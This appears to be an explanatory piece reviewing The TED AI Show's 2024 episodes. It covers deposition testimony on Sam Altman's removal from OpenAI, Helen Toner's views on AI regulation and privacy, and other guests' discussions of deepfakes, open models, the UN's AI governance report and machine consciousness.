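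Murati's role is less clear. She testified that Altman undermined her, pitted executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear, and that problems continued after he came back. She nevertheless wanted him reinstated. She said that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had not followed a trustworthy process or been open about their reasons. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field (2026) thought her documents mostly made her own story more confusing.

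A person can consistently think that a chief executive manages badly and that his sudden removal will destroy the company. In 2024 Murati told staff that she had given feedback only when directors asked for it, and that Altman had already heard all of it. Her testimony fits that statement reasonably well. It fits less well with Toner's claim that both executives considered Altman the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI, if Murati was the second of them. Sutskever clearly held that view in November 2023, but the reported testimony does not show that Murati did.

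Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". Heath reported that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, which gave him a financial motive to change sides, but Sutskever denied under oath that he had worried about losing them. His explanation supports part of Toner's account of the staff revolt: people could want Altman back to save the company without having decided that the directors were wrong about him.

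McCauley went further than the executives and described a "culture of lying" in which staff copied Altman's behavior. The critique had warned in 2024 that such general complaints are easy to find at any large company. McCauley made hers under oath and in her own name, but she was partly repeating what others had told the board.

### Altman's earlier jobs

Toner's statement that Y Combinator had fired Altman was probably her clearest mistake. The Washington Post had reported in November 2023, citing three unnamed people, that the company had asked him to leave. Paul Graham told The Wall Street Journal the following month that "fired" was the wrong word, and he gave a fuller account after the podcast. Altman had been running Y Combinator and OpenAI at the same time. When OpenAI announced its for-profit business with him as chief executive, Graham's wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, told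 Altman that if he was going to work at OpenAI full-time, Y Combinator should find someone else to run it. Altman agreed. Graham said they would have been just as happy if Altman had stayed and given up OpenAI.

Graham is not a neutral source, since he had picked Altman to run Y Combinator, but he and Livingston took part in the events and spoke on the record. Even in his version, Y Combinator made Altman choose between two jobs. That is still very different from being dismissed for misconduct, which Toner's remark implied.

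Sutskever's memo made a harsher claim, that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. When OpenAI's lawyer asked where this came from, Sutskever said he had heard it from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He had not checked it with Lightcap. The passage shows that the outside directors had received the allegation before they voted, but it doesn't add evidence that the allegation was true.

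The Loopt story also rests on anonymous sources, cited by The Wall Street Journal in December 2023. Toner repeated the report accurately and qualified it with "apparently". But Loopt's directors, who could best judge the complaints at the time, rejected them and kept Altman until the company's sale in 2012, with support from the investment firm Sequoia. The complaints did not become public for more than a decade.

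### Fair process

Toner conceded most of the facts on this point. Field and Lopatto reported that she testified the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side before the vote, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or other investors. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he recalled saying, and they answered that it was too late to stop. He told the jury he was angry but also felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman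 Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The lawyer then spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman dishonest, though such a list is weak evidence about any particular incident. He also brought up The New Yorker's investigation of Altman from the previous month before the judge asked him to move on.

The directors defend their secrecy by saying that Altman would have blocked them if he had known. Sutskever gave the same reason for hiding his memo, saying that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Each extra interview would also have increased the risk of a leak. These reasons explain the secrecy, but it meant that the directors acted on claims they had not checked, some of them secondhand. They could have put the specific accusations to Altman at the end, when he could no longer stop the vote,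 but by his account they declined to do even that.

McCauley was also concerned that Bret Taylor, who went on to oversee the WilmerHale review, might not be impartial. Altman had previously proposed him for the board, and she recalled Taylor mentioning that he had known Altman for a long time. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

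OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's connections to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had brought Toner onto the board, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders and Dario Amodei's sister. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic during the weekend after the firing, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call in which the Amodeis were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and said the talks ended very quickly. Toner called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". By then the directors were looking for someone to run a company whose staff were starting to leave, so the talks are weak evidence that Toner had wanted a merger before she voted.

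## What Toner and other guests said about AI's risks and benefits

Toner spent most of her interview on AI policy. Sidhu told listeners afterwards that he had expected someone who thought "the more laws the better", but that she was not like that at all. She wanted rules for some uses of AI, thought existing law could handle others, and expected people to get used to much of the rest.

Toner told The TED AI Show that Spotify could pick her songs however it liked, because nobody suffers from a bad playlist. But AI systems often discriminate, she said, and people need to be able to ask why a system turned them down for a loan, a house or parole. She also worried that more advanced AI would spread dangerous skills, for example by giving an amateur hacker the abilities of a top team at the US National Security Agency.

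Toner thought many of AI's risks did not call for new laws. Discrimination by race or gender is already illegal in many settings, and transport and banking regulators already deal with self-driving cars and AI in banks. These agencies may just need more staff or slightly different powers. The big exception was privacy, where Toner said the US had no federal laws. That is too strong, since federal laws protect medical records and young children's data online, but the US had no general federal law on what companies may do with personal information.

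As examples of surveillance, Sidhu described how Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, used facial recognition to turn away lawyers involved in lawsuits against its parent company, and how a coffee-shop camera timed customers' visits and counted the drinks each barista made. Toner replied that a barista has always been able to notice a regular customer, but that collecting the same information automatically and selling it around the country is different. She mentioned a woman, eight months pregnant, who had contractions in a jail cell after police arrested her on a false facial-recognition match. Toner still opposed a total ban and was more inclined to restrict private companies.

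### Reporting rather than approval

Toner gave three reasons why AI is hard to regulate. It is used in so many ways and industries that it is hard to get an overview. It also changes faster than governments can make policy. Finally, experts disagree about where it is going, and she said that five experts would give five different answers, often very confidently. She considered this disagreement the biggest obstacle because policymakers like to act on a scientific consensus. Without one, they cannot tell whom to listen to or which problems to worry about.

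She therefore preferred policies that would give governments better information. She praised a requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order that companies training especially advanced AI systems report certain facts about them to the government. The companies did not need permission to build the systems. She also supported public funding for the science of measuring AI, because researchers were "really bad" at telling how good a system was or which of two was better.

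As an example of the alternative, Sidhu cited India, which had recently told companies to get approval before deploying any AI model, then reversed the decision after a backlash. A reporting rule is easier to defend because officials do not have to know in advance which models are dangerous. But a report does not stop anyone, so a government that learns about a dangerous model still needs some power to act.

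Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day before the show's last original episode, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Toner had praised the rule for what it required of companies, but did not discuss how easily the next president could remove it.

Toner had some sympathy for lawmakers who turn to companies for help, since a typical Senate staffer may cover technology along with trade, veterans' affairs, agriculture and education. Companies know their products, and officials who never talk to them can write bad rules. But she wanted companies to have a seat at the table, not 99 seats out of 100, with independent groups also there to point out when a company was serving itself. She described her employer, CSET, as "totally independent", but its founding grant came from Open Philanthropy, which had long treated advanced AI as a serious danger.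 Lawmakers therefore have reason to ask who funds the independent groups too.

### A gradual handover

When asked to describe a dystopia, Toner began with a world much like the present, in which automated systems make important decisions badly and people cannot question them. She mentioned existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or its future, only in passing. She recalled a speech in which Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, suggested that losing health cover because of an algorithm's error is existential for an elderly person.

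Toner's own fear was closer to *WALL-E*, the 2008 Pixar film in which people spend their lives in mobile chairs while machines feed and entertain them. Companies make money by offering what people want in the moment, which may differ from what makes a life fulfilling. People could also hand over more and more of the important decisions to computers that have no concept of meaning, beauty or joy. She thought this could happen gradually, with no "dramatic big event".

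People could lose control over the future this way without any machine turning against them. This would be hard to regulate because each step would look like a convenience, and her reporting rule would not catch it.

Toner thought AI could help with climate change, make energy cheaper and more abundant, and improve farming so that more people have enough food. She also hoped later generations would be able to choose their own future. She advised listeners not to be intimidated by technologists, because even the best experts do not understand how AI works.

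### Deepfakes and bias

Sidhu also asked about scammers who use AI to copy a relative's voice and pretend to have kidnapped them. Toner advised people not to use voice recognition for their bank accounts, but she did not think the problem necessarily needed new rules. She expected most people to know the trick within about five years. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she discussed "adaptation buffers", the periods between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced AI and when it spreads to everyone, which society can use to prepare.

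Sam Gregory, the guest on the show's first episode, heads WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. He works on a kind of deception that is harder to adapt to. In its description of his earlier talk, *When AI can fake reality, who can you trust?* (Gregory, 2023), TED warned that realistic fakes could "lead us to dismiss reality". People who distrust video are harder to fool with a fake, but a government may also find it easier to persuade them that a genuine video of an atrocity is fake.

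Content provenance could help with both problems. A camera that supports it attaches a record to each photo and signs the record with a secret digital key. Editing software can add signed entries, and an AI image generator can sign what it produces. Anyone can then check the signatures, and the check fails if someone has since altered the file. Toner thought this was promising but did not expect it ever to be perfect. A missing signature proves little, because records can be removed and many genuine photos never had one. A valid signature shows where a file came from, but the photographer may still have staged the scene.

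Toner emphasized the role of platforms. Even if nobody can stop people from making harmful material, she said, platforms such as Facebook and Instagram can still detect, suppress and report it. Gregory argued in a later statement, published in WITNESS's *News and Events*, that "we cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries". He wanted transparency and accountability at every stage, which would include the companies that build the models. His approach requires more from industry, but without it platforms would have much less information to help them detect fakes.

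Patrick Lin, a technology ethicist, was sceptical about technical fixes for bias. In his episode, *Why we can't fix bias with more AI*, he argued that "technology alone won't suffice", according to the description in My Podcast Data's episode list. The subjects included historically inaccurate images and life-and-death decisions in hospitals. In a well-known case of such inaccuracy earlier in 2024, Google's Gemini image generator, which the company had tuned to show people of varied backgrounds, produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google then suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

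Engineers can test whether a file has changed since a camera signed it, and they can measure how often a hospital's software gives different answers for different groups of patients. But someone still has to decide which of those differences are unfair, so Toner's demand for a way to challenge decisions matters even if the software improves. In October, the journalist Hilke Schellmann similarly argued for transparency, regulation and oversight of the AI tools that employers use to hire and fire.

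### Hype and ability

In July 2024, two guests, appearing a week apart, discussed how capable AI really was. Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, talked about whether AI would "eat software". TED predicted in its description of the episode that "someday soon, anyone will be able to build an app or a game", but also raised the worry that human programmers would become obsolete. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, so Dohmke had a commercial interest in the optimistic answer.

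Gary Marcus, who had publicly defended Toner a few weeks earlier, followed him. He warned that believing the hype about generative AI might distract people from building the kind of AI they want. The episode also covered whether people were mistaking the skills of tools like ChatGPT for genuine intelligence. In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus made the more testable claim that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

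Later progress has favoured the optimists, and coding has changed about as much as Dohmke's episode suggested it might. In October 2024, less than four months after the episode, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By late 2026, AI agents were completing long programming tasks by themselves, though human engineers still set the tasks and checked the results.

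Progress in mathematics is even harder to reconcile with Marcus's view, because it shows that language models, whatever their limits in 2024, were not close to the end of their progress. Later in July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. That score would have earned a silver medal, but the systems relied on specialised mathematical software as well as language models. A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems in ordinary prose, enough for gold. By late 2026, AI was also doing research mathematics.

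Marcus's warning about hype is harder to dismiss, because even a technology that improves quickly can fall short of what its sellers promise. A high competition score also cannot show whether a different kind of AI would have served people better.

### Open models

Within five weeks that autumn, Sidhu interviewed guests from three companies that depend on open models, which anyone can download and run. Ragavan Srinivasan, a vice-president at Meta, discussed Llama, which Meta had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and was giving away for free. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face described how his company had stopped building a chatbot in private and begun sharing its work with an online community. The third company was Civitai, where people share models that generate images.

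TED summarised Wolf's case for openness as a challenge to "existing power structures in the AI world". If only a few companies hold the best models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules. The case against openness is that a company can no longer control how people use a model after releasing it. TED raised this concern about Llama, noting that people could use it for fan-made entertainment or for projects without "the public's well-being in mind". Civitai's founders stressed the need for boundaries to protect users, but acknowledged that "not-safe-for-work" content had been important in the development of image tools.

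Sidhu had raised this problem with Toner in May, suggesting that only a monitor on every computer could control models already public. She thought there were many options in between. Hugging Face had removed models it considered offensive or dangerous, and she said this meaningfully reduced their use, because the site exists to make models easy to find and run.

Her argument works best for casual misuse. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate may give up if the tool takes an afternoon to find, but a criminal group will keep looking, and copies already downloaded will remain available. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, partly by helping novices. It expected the most sophisticated uses to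 remain with well-resourced groups for the time being. Toner's worry about a basement hacker was therefore realistic, though such a hacker could not yet match a national agency. Keeping every model closed would not remove the danger, since people can misuse closed models too.

### The United Nations report

Toner talked mostly about American agencies and lawmakers, while Ian Bremmer wanted countries to work together. On the show, Bremmer discussed *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a United Nations advisory body. He was one of the body's 39 experts, according to GZERO Media's *Can the UN get the world to agree on AI safety*.

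Bremmer and Sidhu (2024), in *The UN Is Speaking Up About AI*, discussed what could happen if markets alone directed AI. According to a machine-written summary of the conversation, the main worries were that a few technologists could gain enormous power and that companies could neglect poor countries because there is little money to be made there. The UN's proposals included a network to provide poorer countries with expertise, computing power and training data, and a global fund to pay for it. Bremmer also argued at the UN General Assembly that month that AI could help reduce hunger and provide clean water, as GZERO Media's *Ian Bremmer and Amina Mohammed on the promise and peril of AI* recounts.

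He was also cautious about how much difference open models would make. Meta was investing in them, but most of the money was going elsewhere, and probably only a few companies and governments could handle the computing power, energy and water that AI requires. If he was right, Wolf's community can spread the use of AI widely while a few organisations still shape the most advanced models.

The UN first wanted countries to agree on what AI can do and where the dangers are, rather than to enforce rules. It proposed an international scientific panel to help, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such a panel could give policymakers the consensus they lack, and so address the problem Toner considered the hardest. But a report on AI could be out of date before governments had read it, whereas climate scientists can take years over a major assessment because the basic physics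 does not change in the meantime. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025.

Bremmer and Sidhu also discussed stronger measures, such as arms-control agreements on AI and a technology stability board like the Financial Stability Board, through which governments watch for threats to the world's banks and markets. These measures are suited to the dangers they talked about, including market crashes, attacks on infrastructure and weapons that select and kill people without human control. But they would require far more trust between rival powers than a shared scientific report does.

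Bremmer and Toner both accepted that governments lack the expertise to manage without the companies. Toner worried more about companies taking over the conversation, while Bremmer was concerned that many countries were not part of it.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, discussed the difference between intelligence and consciousness (inner experience and awareness) on the show in December. He worried that people had begun to think of AI systems as conscious minds rather than useful tools.

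He had explained his reasoning in his first TED talk, in 2017. He thinks consciousness has more to do with being a living organism than with intelligence, which is a matter of what a system can do. The University of Sussex's *Conscious machines* quotes him as saying that a creature need not be clever to suffer, but "you probably do have to be alive". On this view, a chatbot could become far more capable than any human without feeling anything.

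Many philosophers and scientists would dispute Seth's claim about life. If consciousness depends on how a brain processes information rather than what it is made of, a computer could in principle be conscious too. Seth's narrower point still holds, because even someone who thinks machines could be conscious needs more evidence than a high test score. He has kept his position as the models have improved. In a TED talk in April 2026, he argued that conscious AI is very unlikely and a very bad idea (Kossowska, 2026, *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk*).

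His concern applied to some of the show's other guests. In June, Sidhu had interviewed Purnendu Mukherjee for the episode *Your next best friend may be 100% AI* (2024). Mukherjee's company, Convai, helps developers make video-game characters that can hold a conversation.

### The guests and what they left out

Of the 24 original episodes in 2024, 11 had a guest from a company that builds or sells AI. Another featured Sal Khan, whose nonprofit Khan Academy had launched an AI tutor. Nine had independent researchers, critics or journalists, including Toner, Marcus, Lin and Seth. The other three were the voice-mode episode, an interview with an artist, and an interview with an official from the US military's research agency.

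Company guests became more common late in the year. Through September, independent guests outnumbered them by seven episodes to four. From October to December, seven of the 11 episodes had company guests and two had independent guests. Many of the company episodes were about benefits, such as better dubbing for films, faster training for robots and easier web searches. Sidhu also asked about risks, and the guests often had practical knowledge that an outside critic would lack, though they also had products to sell.

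The risks that came up most were ones people could already see, including deepfakes, bias, surveillance and lost jobs. None of TED's descriptions of the original episodes mentions human extinction or people losing control of AI, though these subjects may have come up in conversation, as existential risk briefly did with Toner. This is a surprising gap for a show about how AI might change everything. A year before it began, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Altman, had signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

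TED eventually shared an episode on the subject in the show's feed on 11 April 2025, almost three months after Sidhu had signed off. The episode, the first part of the Vox series *Good Robot*, was about a thinker who had warned of AI's "catastrophic potential" long before most people were paying attention.
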